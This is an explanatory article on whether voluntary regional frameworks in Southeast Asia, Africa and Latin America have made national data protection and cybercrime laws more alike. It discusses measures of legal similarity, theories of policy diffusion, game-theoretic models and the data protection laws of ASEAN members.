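# Do non-binding regional frameworks make national technology laws converge?

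## Regional frameworks and the meaning of convergence

Since about 2005, regional organizations in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America have issued texts meant to bring their member states' technology laws closer together. The term *regional framework* covers all of these texts, from short declarations to model statutes and full treaties. Most are soft law, meaning written commitments between states that create no legal obligation.

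Regional frameworks have the longest record in two fields, data protection and cybercrime. Data protection law governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about people. Cybercrime law defines offenses such as breaking into a computer system, and gives the police powers to obtain electronic evidence. Differences between national laws cause problems in both fields. A company that serves ten national markets may need ten compliance programs, and a state will often refuse to extradite a suspect for an act that its own law does not punish. Regional bodies have more recently begun to issue guidance on artificial intelligence, also to reduce differences between national laws, and the record in the two older fields can help judge whether that guidance is likely to work.

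### The organizations and their powers

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) gives the organization legal personality, so it can conclude agreements in its own name, but does not give it a legislature. Members decide by consultation and consensus, and they promise not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Article 5 requires them to pass any domestic legislation needed to meet their membership obligations, but this duty does not apply to a voluntary framework, which contains no obligations. For economic commitments, the Charter also permits an "ASEAN Minus X" formula, under which willing members go ahead and the rest join later, provided that all members agree to use it. Serious breaches and unresolved disputes go to the summit of heads of state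 and government, where the accused member also has a seat.

The African Union (AU), with 55 members, has stronger powers on paper. Its Assembly of heads of state and government can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. Under the AU's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the Assembly could issue regulations, which apply in all member states, and directives, which bind members to an objective but let them choose the means. Members that failed to carry out either could face sanctions, up to losing transport and communication links with other members. Recommendations, declarations and resolutions were not binding. The Assembly adopted a realigned edition of these rules in 2021. For data protection and cybercrime, the AU wrote a treaty, the Malabo Convention, instead of issuing regulations or directives. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it,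 meaning those that formally accept it as binding after signing.

The AU works alongside eight regional economic communities, each with its own treaty. Four of them have written data protection texts: the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the East African Community (EAC) and the Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS). *RECs*, King'ori's 2024 comparison for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that only ECOWAS had made its text mandatory. ECOWAS can do this because it amended its treaty in 2006 so that supplementary acts, regulations and directives enter into force after publication, without national ratification (ECOWAS 2006). The EAC has a legislative assembly but chose to issue only recommendations on data protection.

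Memberships also overlap. The Democratic Republic of the Congo belongs to the EAC, SADC and ECCAS, so its drafters can consult three regional texts as well as the Malabo Convention. King'ori lists this abundance of texts as one cause of fragmentation.

In Latin America, the main texts come from two bodies with little power over national law. One is the Organization of American States (OAS), which spans the whole hemisphere, including the United States and Canada. Its General Assembly can pass non-binding resolutions and can also open treaties for signature, which bind the states that ratify them. In 2021 the Assembly approved a non-binding set of updated data protection principles, which the OAS's advisory committee of jurists had drafted. The OAS has no cybercrime treaty of its own, but its justice ministers have encouraged members to consider the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty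 of the Council of Europe (a human rights organization separate from the European Union) that states outside Europe may join.

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network is even looser. Since 2003 it has linked data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law, from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. No treaty gives it authority over governments. Its 2017 standards have the same purpose as soft law but, strictly speaking, are not quite soft law, because they are a commitment among regulators rather than states.

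### A scale of bindingness

Regional frameworks fall into seven kinds, from the lightest to the heaviest. A *declaration* announces shared aims, as ASEAN's leaders did for cybercrime in 2017. *Principles* set out in general terms what national law should contain. A *guide* adds advice on how to put that content into practice. A *model law* is a drafted statute that states may copy, change or ignore. None of these four creates a legal obligation, but each is more detailed than the last. Detail matters for convergence because a parliament can copy a framework's clauses into national law, but must write its own if the framework only states aims.

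The weakest obligation comes from a treaty that a state has *signed but not ratified*, which requires the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The African Union (2014) adopted the Malabo Convention on 27 June 2014, but it took nine years to gain enough ratifications to take effect. ASEAN's digital economy agreement is also signed but not yet in force. According to Cepeda (2026), it takes effect 180 days after the signing on 14 November 2026. A *treaty in force* binds only its parties. The strongest obligation comes from a *directly binding community act*, which binds every member of the organization without ratification.

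ASEAN's main data protection text, the *Framework on Personal Data Protection* (2016), is not legally binding. Paragraph 2 states that the document "serves only as a record of the Participants' intentions" and creates no "obligations under domestic or international law". Paragraph 3 states that members "will endeavour to cooperate, promote and implement in their domestic laws and regulations" a list of principles on matters such as consent, accuracy, security, access and transfers abroad. A government that does not try to implement these principles therefore breaches no legal obligation under the Framework.

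The remaining paragraphs loosen the framework further. A member may exempt any sector, postpone the whole framework by writing to the others, or leave on six months' notice. Members settle disputes through talks, without a tribunal. They do not have to report progress, so ASEAN has no official record of which members tried to follow the framework, and finding out requires reading the national laws.

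| Instrument | Year | Legal force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN declaration on cybercrime | 2017 | Declaration | Meetings of ministers and officials |
| ASEAN data protection framework | 2016 | Principles | No reporting duty, no tribunal |
| OAS updated privacy principles | 2021 | Principles | Promotion by OAS legal bodies |
| Ibero-American data protection standards | 2017 | Principles, in near-statutory detail | Promotion by the network of regulators |
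| EAC cyberlaw framework (both fields) | 2010 | Guide | Each government designs its own authority |
| SADC model laws (both fields) | 2012 | Model laws | No duty to adopt |
| ECCAS model laws (both fields) | 2013 | Model laws | No duty to adopt |
| Malabo Convention (both fields) | 2014, in force 2023 | Treaty in force, for states that ratify | National authorities; no continental enforcer |
| Budapest Convention (cybercrime) | 2001, in force 2004 | Treaty in force, for states that join | A committee of the parties reviews implementation |
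| ECOWAS cybercrime directive | 2011 | Community act, binding as to its aims | Members must write the aims into national law |
| ECOWAS data protection act | 2010, revised 2026 | Community act | The ECOWAS court can hear cases against members |

Article 2 of the ECOWAS data protection act requires member governments to "establish a legal framework" for privacy. Although the act is described as "directly binding," a company in Liberia acquires duties of its own only when Liberia passes a statute. By King'ori's list, eleven of the fifteen states then in ECOWAS had data protection laws in early 2024. Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone did not, fourteen years after ECOWAS (2010) adopted the act. Individuals and states can in principle take the matter to the ECOWAS Court of Justice, but Agelebe (2020), in *Implementation of the ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection*,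 argues that ECOWAS lacks the institutions to make its laws enforceable across its members, so the act works in practice as a model.

After King'ori's count, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which all had data protection laws, left ECOWAS in January 2025. The business lawyer Lukanda reports in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework* that the remaining heads of state adopted a revised act on 19 July 2026. The act adds duties such as reporting data breaches, but member states have yet to implement it.

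### Four meanings of convergence

Convergence means that national laws become more alike over time, but people who say that a region's laws have converged may mean any of four developments.

The simplest form of convergence is more countries having a law at all. Africa has converged in this sense, since King'ori counted more than 35 countries with data protection rules by early 2024. But such a count treats a five-page statute the same as a detailed code, and it doesn't show whether a company could follow one set of procedures in both countries.

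Convergence can also mean that the texts of national laws become more similar. This sense compares the laws with each other, regardless of where their shared content came from. Two countries that both copy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has applied since 2018, converge in this sense even if neither consulted a regional framework.

A narrower claim is that national laws move toward the regional text itself. A regional body must show this to take credit for convergence. ASEAN's *Framework on Digital Data Governance*, a 2018 sequel to the data protection framework, lists harmonizing members' data regulations as one of its purposes.

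Finally, authorities and courts may come to apply the laws in the same way. Identical clauses on data breaches have different effects if one country has a staffed regulator that issues fines and its neighbor has never appointed one. King'ori notes that some African states have not yet created a data protection authority, and that others have one that is not yet operating.

Evidence for one of these developments is weak evidence for the others. Much of the disagreement over regional frameworks comes from people who count statutes to support claims about influence or enforcement.

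### How to measure likeness

Researchers usually compare the texts of laws by listing possible features (a consent rule, a right to correct one's data, a duty to report breaches) and marking each one present or absent in each statute. A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features that two laws share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Suppose that law A contains 8 features and law B contains 7, and that they share 5. Adding 8 and 7 counts the shared features twice, so the number that appear in either law is 8 + 7 − 5 = 10. The similarity is therefore

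$$J(A,B)=\frac{5}{10}=0.5$$

and the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, is also 0.5. Identical checklists have a distance of 0, and laws with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Features that both laws lack do not enter the sum. This is sensible, since otherwise two nearly empty statutes would look alike merely because of everything they leave out.

Measuring convergence requires scores from at least two dates, and it also matters what the laws move toward. Suppose a regional text has 6 features, and laws A and B both contain the same 4 of them. Law A's similarity to the regional text is 4/10, or 0.40, and law B's is 4/9, or 0.44. Both countries then add the same three rules from the GDPR, none of which were in the regional text or either law before. The two laws now share 8 features out of 13, and their similarity to each other rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Their similarity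 to the regional text falls to 0.31 for law A and 0.33 for law B. The laws have converged while moving away from the text that was supposed to bring them together. This is plausible because the GDPR contains a right to move one's data to another provider and a duty to report breaches, and ASEAN's 2016 principles contain neither.

New laws can also change the average similarity. If a third country passes an unusual statute with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the original two laws, the average across pairs falls from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or 0.3, even though more countries now have a law.

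The score also depends on the checklist. Broad items such as "has a rule on consent" make almost all data protection laws look alike, whereas narrow items show differences in the exceptions, which account for much of the practical effect. The measure also gives every feature the same weight, so a rule on direct marketing counts as much as an independent regulator. Researchers can instead compare runs of identical words, which gives better evidence of copying but works poorly across languages and misses rephrased rules.

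### Why likeness does not prove influence

Two national laws may resemble a regional text because all three are based on an older source. King'ori traces the ECOWAS, SADC and ECCAS texts to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the GDPR. If a West African statute limits the use of data to a stated purpose, that rule could have come from ECOWAS, the EU or a neighboring country. The preamble to ASEAN's 2016 framework likewise refers to the privacy framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a wider trade forum.

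A national law can also influence the regional text. ASEAN's principles allow organizations to use data only for purposes that "a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances". Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act had that wording in 2012, four years before ASEAN adopted it. A high similarity score between Singapore's law and the framework is therefore not evidence that the framework changed anything in Singapore.

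Four checks help to tell these possibilities apart. The easiest to apply is timing. A regional text cannot have caused a law or draft that came before it. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda already had draft bills when the EAC set up its task force on cyberlaws in December 2007, so the framework did not prompt those bills, although it might have influenced later versions. Timing alone cannot establish influence, since a law that came after a regional text may also have come after the GDPR.

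Provisions found in only one of the possible source texts are stronger evidence of a law's origin. The SADC model law, for example, restricts transfers of personal data even to other SADC members if they have not adopted the model law, while the ECOWAS and ECCAS texts restrict only transfers that leave the community. The same restriction in a southern African statute would suggest SADC influence. This check can mislead if the comparison omits a possible source. The Malabo Convention contains a ban on direct marketing without consent similar to ECOWAS's, but the ban would seem unique to ECOWAS if its text were compared only with those of SADC and ECCAS, which merely let people object.

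Comparing members with non-members helps separate a regional framework's effect from any worldwide convergence. Suppose the average similarity of members' laws rises from 0.30 to 0.50 over ten years, while in comparable countries outside the region it rises from 0.30 to 0.45. About 0.05 of the rise is then attributable to the framework, but only if similarity would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. Comparable countries are hard to find, and if some of them copy the regional text, the comparison will understate its effect.

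Drafting records come closest to direct evidence that a regional framework influenced a national law. Explanatory notes, committee reports, successive versions of a bill and the papers of foreign consultants can show which texts the drafters consulted. These records need careful reading, because governments sometimes cite a regional framework out of courtesy, or to lend authority to a bill they had already written. King'ori reports that South Africa looked to the 2012 SADC model law when it framed its own rules. Parliament passed the South African act in 2013, which is consistent with that report, but the government had introduced the bill in 2009. Only a comparison of the bill's successive drafts could show which clauses, if any, changed because of the model law.

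## Three views of what voluntary frameworks achieve

The origin of most data protection laws, including South Africa's, can be explained in more than one way, and which explanation people favor depends largely on what they think a non-binding text can do. The *soft-law view* is that voluntary frameworks change national laws, but slowly. The *skeptical view* is that most of the resemblance between national laws has other causes and would have appeared without the regional text. The *interoperability view* is that regional bodies should help different laws work together rather than try to make them identical.

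### Why governments choose soft law

Political scientists who study how states design agreements argue that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law, even though binding promises are easier to trust. A state that breaks a treaty risks its reputation and sometimes a court case. These scholars describe softness along three dimensions: how strongly a text obliges states, how precise its rules are, and how much authority it gives to a third party such as a court. ASEAN's 2016 data protection framework is low on all three, while the SADC model law is precise but creates no obligation.

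One reason to choose a softer text is to preserve sovereignty. A government that ratifies a data protection treaty gives up some control over its own companies, ministries and police. It gives up more if an outside court can interpret the treaty, because it then can't be sure what it has agreed to. Soft law leaves governments more control, so more of them will accept it, and sooner. The Malabo Convention took nine years to collect enough ratifications to enter into force, whereas ASEAN's framework didn't need to be ratified.

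Soft law also lets countries learn from experience. Lawmakers cannot foresee all the effects of rules for a new technology, and correcting a mistake in a treaty means renegotiating it with every party. Under a voluntary framework, each country can try its own version and revise it after seeing the results. Members at different stages can also endorse the same principles and carry them out at different speeds.

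A third argument is that soft law makes binding rules easier to agree on later. Officials who have worked with shared definitions for ten years have less to negotiate when they write a treaty. ASEAN followed this order, with voluntary frameworks in 2016 and 2018 and a binding digital economy agreement in 2026. But the order alone is weak evidence that the frameworks helped, since members might have wanted the agreement for trade reasons even without them.

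Soft law can also hinder binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, discuss hard and soft law as antagonists as well as alternatives and complements. For instance, a government that dislikes a proposed treaty can promote a voluntary guide and argue that it makes the treaty unnecessary.

### How governments adapt outside ideas

These arguments explain why governments sign soft law, but not why they would act on it afterwards. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Acharya proposes an explanation based on Southeast Asia called *localization*, in which local actors rework a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs and practices. The concept comes from historians of the region, some of whom argued that early Southeast Asian rulers had sought out Indian ideas about kingship instead of receiving them from conquerors or traders. The rulers took what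 strengthened their authority and kept older local beliefs, such as the belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy.

Localization usually starts with resistance, because people doubt the foreign idea is useful or fear it will undermine what they have. It moves forward if respected local figures, whom nobody regards as agents of outsiders, argue that the idea would strengthen existing institutions. They then *graft* the idea onto a local norm that already covers similar ground and *prune* the parts that do not fit. Acharya expects localization when people still regard the existing order as legitimate but find it inadequate for a new problem. If the order has already lost its legitimacy, a foreign norm may replace it altogether.

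Acharya applies the theory to two proposals for reforming ASEAN. In the early 1990s, advocates brought in "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe, and recast it for Asia as "cooperative security". ASEAN responded by formalizing security talks among its members and taking a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. In the late 1990s, a proposal called "flexible engagement" would have loosened the rule against interfering in other members' affairs, but it produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how well local actors could fit each idea to ASEAN's existing norms.

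A similar process could shape a data protection law. A ministry might add the regional principle on data security to its existing rules for banks and drop the idea of an independent authority with power to investigate ministries. The resulting law would have a low similarity score even though the regional text had influenced it.

If this defense of soft law treats similar laws as evidence of influence and dissimilar laws as evidence of localization, no comparison of texts could count against it. To make the claim testable, its supporters need evidence of the borrowing itself, such as drafting records. Acharya's cases also concern ideas that moved from the wider world into a regional organization. Applying them to national legislation requires the further assumption that ideas move from the organization into its members' statutes in the same way.

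Regional bodies describe a more direct effect. The 2017 Ibero-American standards, for example, offer common principles for states to adopt so that the region has uniform rules, and ASEAN has also named harmonization as a goal. These are statements of intent, and the bodies making them have an interest in claiming success.

### Other causes of similar laws

Skeptics can draw on a large body of research into *policy diffusion*, the spread of policies from one government to another. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) reviews this research and sorts the proposed causes of convergence into five groups. The table lists them, with an invented example of each from data protection.

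| Cause | Why a government acts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition | A stronger state or an international institution demands it | A lender makes a loan conditional on a privacy statute |
| International harmonization | International law requires it | A state writes a treaty it has ratified into national law |
| Regulatory competition | It fears losing business to other countries | A state matches its neighbor's rules to keep data centers |
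| Transnational communication | It learns from others, copies them or wants their approval | A ministry adapts a regional model law |
| Independent problem-solving | It faces the same problem as other governments | Several states react separately to large data leaks |

Voluntary frameworks belong under communication. Holzinger and Knill describe how international institutions promote a policy through non-binding agreements, peer review and league tables, which press governments that deviate from the recommended model to justify themselves. They also cite research showing that policies spread faster and more widely among members of the same international institution. ASEAN's data protection framework lacks much of what would put this pressure on governments. It has no reporting duty, so there is little to review or rank.

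Communication can also spread laws without the regional text, for example when a ministry copies a neighbor's statute or the GDPR directly. Holzinger and Knill also note that countries with innovative policies often try to make them the international model, which saves them from adjusting to another country's model later. That would explain the Singaporean wording in ASEAN's framework.

To illustrate independent problem-solving, Holzinger and Knill compare governments to people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying one another. They expect independent problem-solving to produce only loose similarity, since some people will put on a hat or run for shelter instead. It could therefore explain why dozens of countries passed some kind of data protection law in the same period, but it is a poor explanation for two countries having the same unusual clause.

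According to the review, a broadly worded voluntary framework is easier for governments to adopt because it requires fewer changes to their existing institutions, but it leaves them free to write very different laws. A regional body can therefore win wide support for its principles without much convergence in the text of national laws.

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) later tested three of the causes in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, using the environmental policies of 24 industrialized countries between 1970 and 2000. They found that policies converged strongly, mainly because of binding harmonization but also, to a considerable degree, because of communication. Regulatory competition did not seem to play a role. The finding on communication gives the soft-law view some support, though environmental ministries in rich countries had more staff and money to act on what they learned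 than many governments in the three regions have.

### The pull of the European market

For data protection, the main rival explanation is the *Brussels effect*, in which EU rules spread abroad without any agreement because companies want access to the EU market. According to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term in 2012, a foreign company that must follow EU rules for its European customers will apply them everywhere if that costs less than running two systems. It then has a reason to lobby its own government for similar rules, so that local competitors face the same costs.

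Bradford lists five conditions for companies to follow EU rules worldwide. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to treat Europe separately. This last condition may fail in data protection if a company can cheaply sort its users by country and give only the Europeans extra rights.

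A law close to the GDPR can help a government obtain an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU. Governments therefore have their own reason to follow the GDPR, even without a regional framework. Such a framework may itself be a product of European influence, as the ECOWAS, SADC and ECCAS texts are.

The Brussels effect is most convincing as an explanation for rules that first appeared in the GDPR, and for countries that sell many digital services to Europe. It is less convincing for countries that trade little with the EU. It helps explain why a government might copy the GDPR into law, but is weaker at explaining why that government would then pay for an authority to enforce the law, unless the reward for copying the GDPR also depends on enforcement.

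### Promises that change nothing

Another skeptical argument concerns the promises themselves. In the 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states usually complied with international agreements even without enforcement. They concluded that states mostly break agreements by accident, because the text is unclear or the government lacks money and staff, and that help and discussion work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that states usually complied but rejected these conclusions.

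Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She hears few wrong notes at concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating a text that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the promises were easy to keep.

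Downs and colleagues propose judging an agreement by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many well-kept treaties look shallow. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, largely matched what both sides already planned to build. States made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. In world trade, by contrast, members strengthened enforcement as the rules became more demanding.

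The paper acknowledges exceptions. Some later arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise. The paper also concedes that its estimates of depth are crude.

The article is about treaties, but its argument applies at least as well to soft law, which is even easier to sign. For example, supporting the EAC's cyberlaw framework required little of Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda, which already had draft bills. If all three had then passed their bills unchanged, a count of statutes would have shown full compliance even though the framework had changed nothing. To show depth, a researcher has to estimate what each law would have contained without the framework.

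### Connecting different laws

Supporters of interoperability think this dispute is about the wrong goal. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, endorsed interoperability in its revised 2013 privacy guidelines, which call on members to support international arrangements that make different privacy frameworks work together. The United States, Japan, Singapore and several other governments also back it through a shared certification scheme for companies. Many firms that operate across borders favor it too, because they need a lawful way to move data and don't much care whether two statutes match.

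The main argument for this view is that national laws are hard to align. Rewriting a statute takes years and reopens old political fights, and a clause that works in a country with specialized courts may fail in one without them. Model contracts and certification let data move between countries while each keeps its own law. Mutual recognition goes further, because a state accepts another state's test or approval as sufficient under its own law.

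Critics object that these arrangements leave weak protection in place. If two countries accept each other's approvals, but one checks companies carefully and the other hardly checks them at all, companies will seek approval from the lax country, and the careful country's rule will lose much of its effect. Holzinger and Knill leave mutual recognition out of their predictions of convergence because it gives states so much leeway that their laws may grow further apart. A person whose data moves under a model contract may also have no data protection authority to complain to in the receiving country.

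Supporters can reply that recognition should apply only to countries that meet a minimum standard. This would deal with the worst cases, but the countries would have to agree on the minimum and on who checks compliance. They would therefore still face the problem of harmonization, though for fewer rules.

### Two games

Whether a voluntary promise is enough depends on the problem it is meant to solve. In *International “Standards” and International Governance*, Abbott (2000) makes the related point that standards play very different roles depending on the circumstances. Two examples from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, show the difference.

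In the first game, countries A and B each choose an electronic format for companies to use when reporting a data breach. Companies save money if both countries choose the same format. In each cell, the first number is the benefit to A and the second is the benefit to B.

| | B chooses format X | B chooses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses format X | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| A chooses format Y | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

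If A expects B to choose X, A gets 4 by choosing X and only 1 by choosing Y. The same is true for B. Once they agree on X, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so it holds without a court or penalty. The two countries still need a way to settle on one format, and a regional guide that recommends X can provide it, so this game supports the soft-law view.

A small change to the example favors interoperability. Suppose A already uses X, B already uses Y, and changing format costs a country 3. If B switched, it would get 4 − 3 = 1, and the two countries together would get 4 + 1 = 5. B has no reason to switch, because 1 is no better than what it has now. If the countries could instead buy software that translates between the formats, at a cost of 1 each, each would get 4 − 1 = 3, for a total of 6, and neither would have to change its law. If switching cost only 1, however, a common format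 would give a total of 4 + 3 = 7, and harmonization would be the better choice.

In the second game, each country chooses between a strict and a weak rule on data security. A strict rule costs the country that adopts it 3, because its companies must pay for better protection. It benefits each country by 2, because the companies hold data about people in both. If both countries are strict, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A is strict, A gets 2 − 3 = −1, while B gets 2.

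| | B adopts a strict rule | B adopts a weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts a strict rule | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A adopts a weak rule | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by choosing the weak rule (2 instead of 1 if B is strict, and 0 instead of −1 if B is weak). The same holds for B. Both therefore choose weak rules and get 0, although each would get 1 if both were strict. A voluntary promise to be strict doesn't change these payoffs, so each country still does better by breaking it. Game theorists call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it favors the skeptical view.

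An outside incentive can change the result. Suppose the EU offers easier access to its market, worth 2, to any country with a strict rule. A strict rule now gives A 3 if B is strict and 1 if B is weak, while a weak rule gives A 2 and 0. Both countries therefore adopt strict rules, and their laws converge with or without a regional framework. A penalty of 2 for having a weak rule would have the same effect, as would any reward or penalty larger than 1 in this example. A treaty without enforcement helps only if breaking it would damage a state's reputation by more than 1.

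Repetition can help too. Suppose that the countries play the game every year, and that each threatens to adopt a weak rule for good if the other does so once. Cheating then brings a country 2 this year and nothing afterwards, whereas staying strict brings 1 every year. If a country values each year's benefit at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, staying strict is worth

$$1+d+d^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-d}$$

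which is at least 2 if *d* is at least one half. A voluntary promise could therefore hold between patient governments. Downs and colleagues use the same logic in a model of trade and show its limits. With tariffs of 100 percent at the start, a treaty that cuts them by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

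Retaliation is also less plausible in data protection than in trade. To punish a neighbor, a parliament would have to weaken its own citizens' rights. It would first have to notice that the neighbor had cheated, which is hard if countries don't report on their compliance.

Real laws combine both games, sometimes in a single clause. Companies that must report data breaches benefit from using the same form in every country, which is a coordination problem. A short deadline and a large fine cost money, and each government may hope that others will impose them first. A country can therefore adopt only the cheap parts of a regional framework. Its Jaccard similarity to the framework may then rise a good deal while protection barely improves.

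Some strict rules are also worth adopting whatever neighboring countries do. If a security rule brings a country a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3, the country gains 1 by adopting it alone and needs no agreement. To an outside observer, its law would look the same as one adopted because of a framework.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about the national laws, and they part on five points:

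- Did national laws follow the regional text? The soft-law view predicts that members passed or changed laws after the framework appeared, and that drafters used it. Skeptics expect many of the laws or drafts to be older, or to leave out whatever would have been costly.
- Where did the shared wording come from? Skeptics expect it to lead back to the EU or a neighboring country more often than to the regional text.
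- Did outside rewards do the work? If so, the countries with the most to gain from access to European data should have moved first and furthest, whichever regional body they belong to.
- Does binding force matter? Downs and colleagues' argument implies that a treaty will do little better than soft law if breaking it costs a state nothing.
- Does the text govern practice? Holzinger and Knill call the adoption of a policy "a poor predictor of its implementation". This matters for interoperability as well, because a state that accepts its neighbor's approvals relies on the neighbor to enforce its own law.

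## Southeast Asia: did data protection laws follow the regional text?

Three members of ASEAN had general data protection laws before ASEAN adopted its framework on 25 November 2016. Malaysia passed its law in 2010, and Singapore and the Philippines passed theirs in 2012. The framework cannot have caused these laws, although it could have influenced later amendments.

Four more members have passed laws since. Thailand passed one in 2019, which took full effect in 2022, and Indonesia passed one in 2022. Vietnam issued a government decree in 2023 and passed a statute in June 2025. Brunei had enacted a law by January 2025 but was not yet applying it, according to *Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications* (2025). This study by Watanabe, Ogura and Oikawa for the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) maps the data rules of the ten countries that were then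 members. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no general law on personal data. Timor-Leste, which joined later, appears to have none either.

| Member | General data protection law | Before or after the 2016 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2010, amended 2024 | Before |
| Philippines | 2012, amendments under study | Before |
| Singapore | 2012, amended 2020–21 | Before |
| Thailand | 2019, in full effect 2022 | After |
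| Indonesia | 2022 | After |
| Vietnam | Decree 2023, statute 2025 | After |
| Brunei | Enacted by January 2025, not yet applied at that date | After |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | None as of January 2025, only narrower rules | – |
| Timor-Leste | None known | – |

The region has converged by number of statutes, from three general data protection laws in 2016 to seven. But the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, seven months before ASEAN adopted its framework, and the four later laws came after both. Either text could therefore have influenced them, and telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what the laws contain.

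### The regional text beside the national laws

The 2016 *Framework on Personal Data Protection* groups its principles under seven headings: consent and purpose, accuracy, security, access and correction, transfers abroad, retention, and accountability. The table compares the framework with the GDPR and with national laws on six points.

| Topic | ASEAN framework | GDPR | National laws |
|---|---|---|---|
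| Legal bases | Consent, or whatever national law authorizes | Six, including consent | Broadly the same six in five countries; only consent in Myanmar |
| Data portability | No rule | A right | In at least six countries |
| Breach notification | No rule | A duty | Some duty in all ten countries studied |
| Transfers abroad | Consent or "reasonable steps" by the company | Adequacy decision, approved safeguards or narrow exceptions | Several different systems |
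| Data localization | No rule | No general requirement | Some form in four of the ten |
| Public bodies | Members may exempt them | Covered, with exceptions | Exempt in Malaysia, covered in the Philippines |

The framework makes consent the normal condition for using personal data, but also accepts any other use that national law permits. The GDPR instead lists six legal bases for using data, including a contract with the person and a company's "legitimate interests". Watanabe and colleagues find that Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand generally recognize all six. This is not good evidence that they followed the framework, which is also compatible with Myanmar's consent-only rule and would allow a much longer list of legal bases. It is not good evidence that they copied the GDPR either, because the EU's 1995 directive already had much the same six.

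Data portability (the right to move one's data to another provider) and breach notification are better tests, because only the GDPR contains them. Singapore added both to its law in 2020–21 and Malaysia in 2024. Watanabe and colleagues also list portability as a right in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

The effect of Singapore's amendments shows up in a small calculation. Take a checklist of nine features, consisting of the framework's seven headings plus portability and breach notification. Singapore's 2012 law covered the seven headings and nothing else on the list, so its Jaccard similarity to the ASEAN text was 7/7, or 1, and its similarity to the GDPR was 7/9, or 0.78. After the amendments the two figures swap. Singapore's law used to match the regional text on this checklist, and it moved away from that text in order to come closer to the European one. (The nine headings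 are broad, but they are enough to show the direction.)

Some GDPR-like rules did not come from the GDPR, though. The Philippine law has had a portability right since 2012, four years before the EU adopted the regulation. The European Commission had proposed such a right in January 2012, so the Philippine drafters may have taken it from the proposal or arrived at it some other way. Watanabe and colleagues describe Malaysia's duty to report breaches as a response to a large leak of personal data there in 2017. Malaysia's need to solve its own problem explains that duty at least as well as borrowing does.

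Rules about foreign companies give clearer evidence of a European source, because the ASEAN text has no such rule, while those in Malaysia and Thailand match the European law of their time. Malaysia's 2010 law covers a company based elsewhere if it uses equipment in Malaysia to process data, unless the data is only in transit. The EU's 1995 directive had the same odd test and the same exception. The GDPR dropped the equipment test and instead covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior. Thailand's 2019 law also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behavior.

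For transfers abroad, the framework leaves the judgment to the company, which must get the person's consent or take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient protects the data. The GDPR gives a larger role to public authorities, which approve destination countries or standard contracts. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, describe how five ASEAN members handle the same problem:

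- Thailand keeps a list of approved countries and also accepts model contracts, both the EU's and ASEAN's own.
- Indonesia has a system close to the European one.
- Singapore accepts certificates from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) privacy scheme as well as equivalent protection in the destination country. The Philippines has joined the same scheme, as Watanabe and colleagues report.
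- Malaysia requires companies to assess the destination country themselves and to review the assessment at least every three years.
- Vietnam lets a company send the data first and file an impact assessment within 60 days.

In 2023, Thailand's regulator issued rules that accept the ASEAN contracts, a real but modest effect of regional soft law. The contracts are a practical tool that companies can use as they stand, not one of the 2016 principles.

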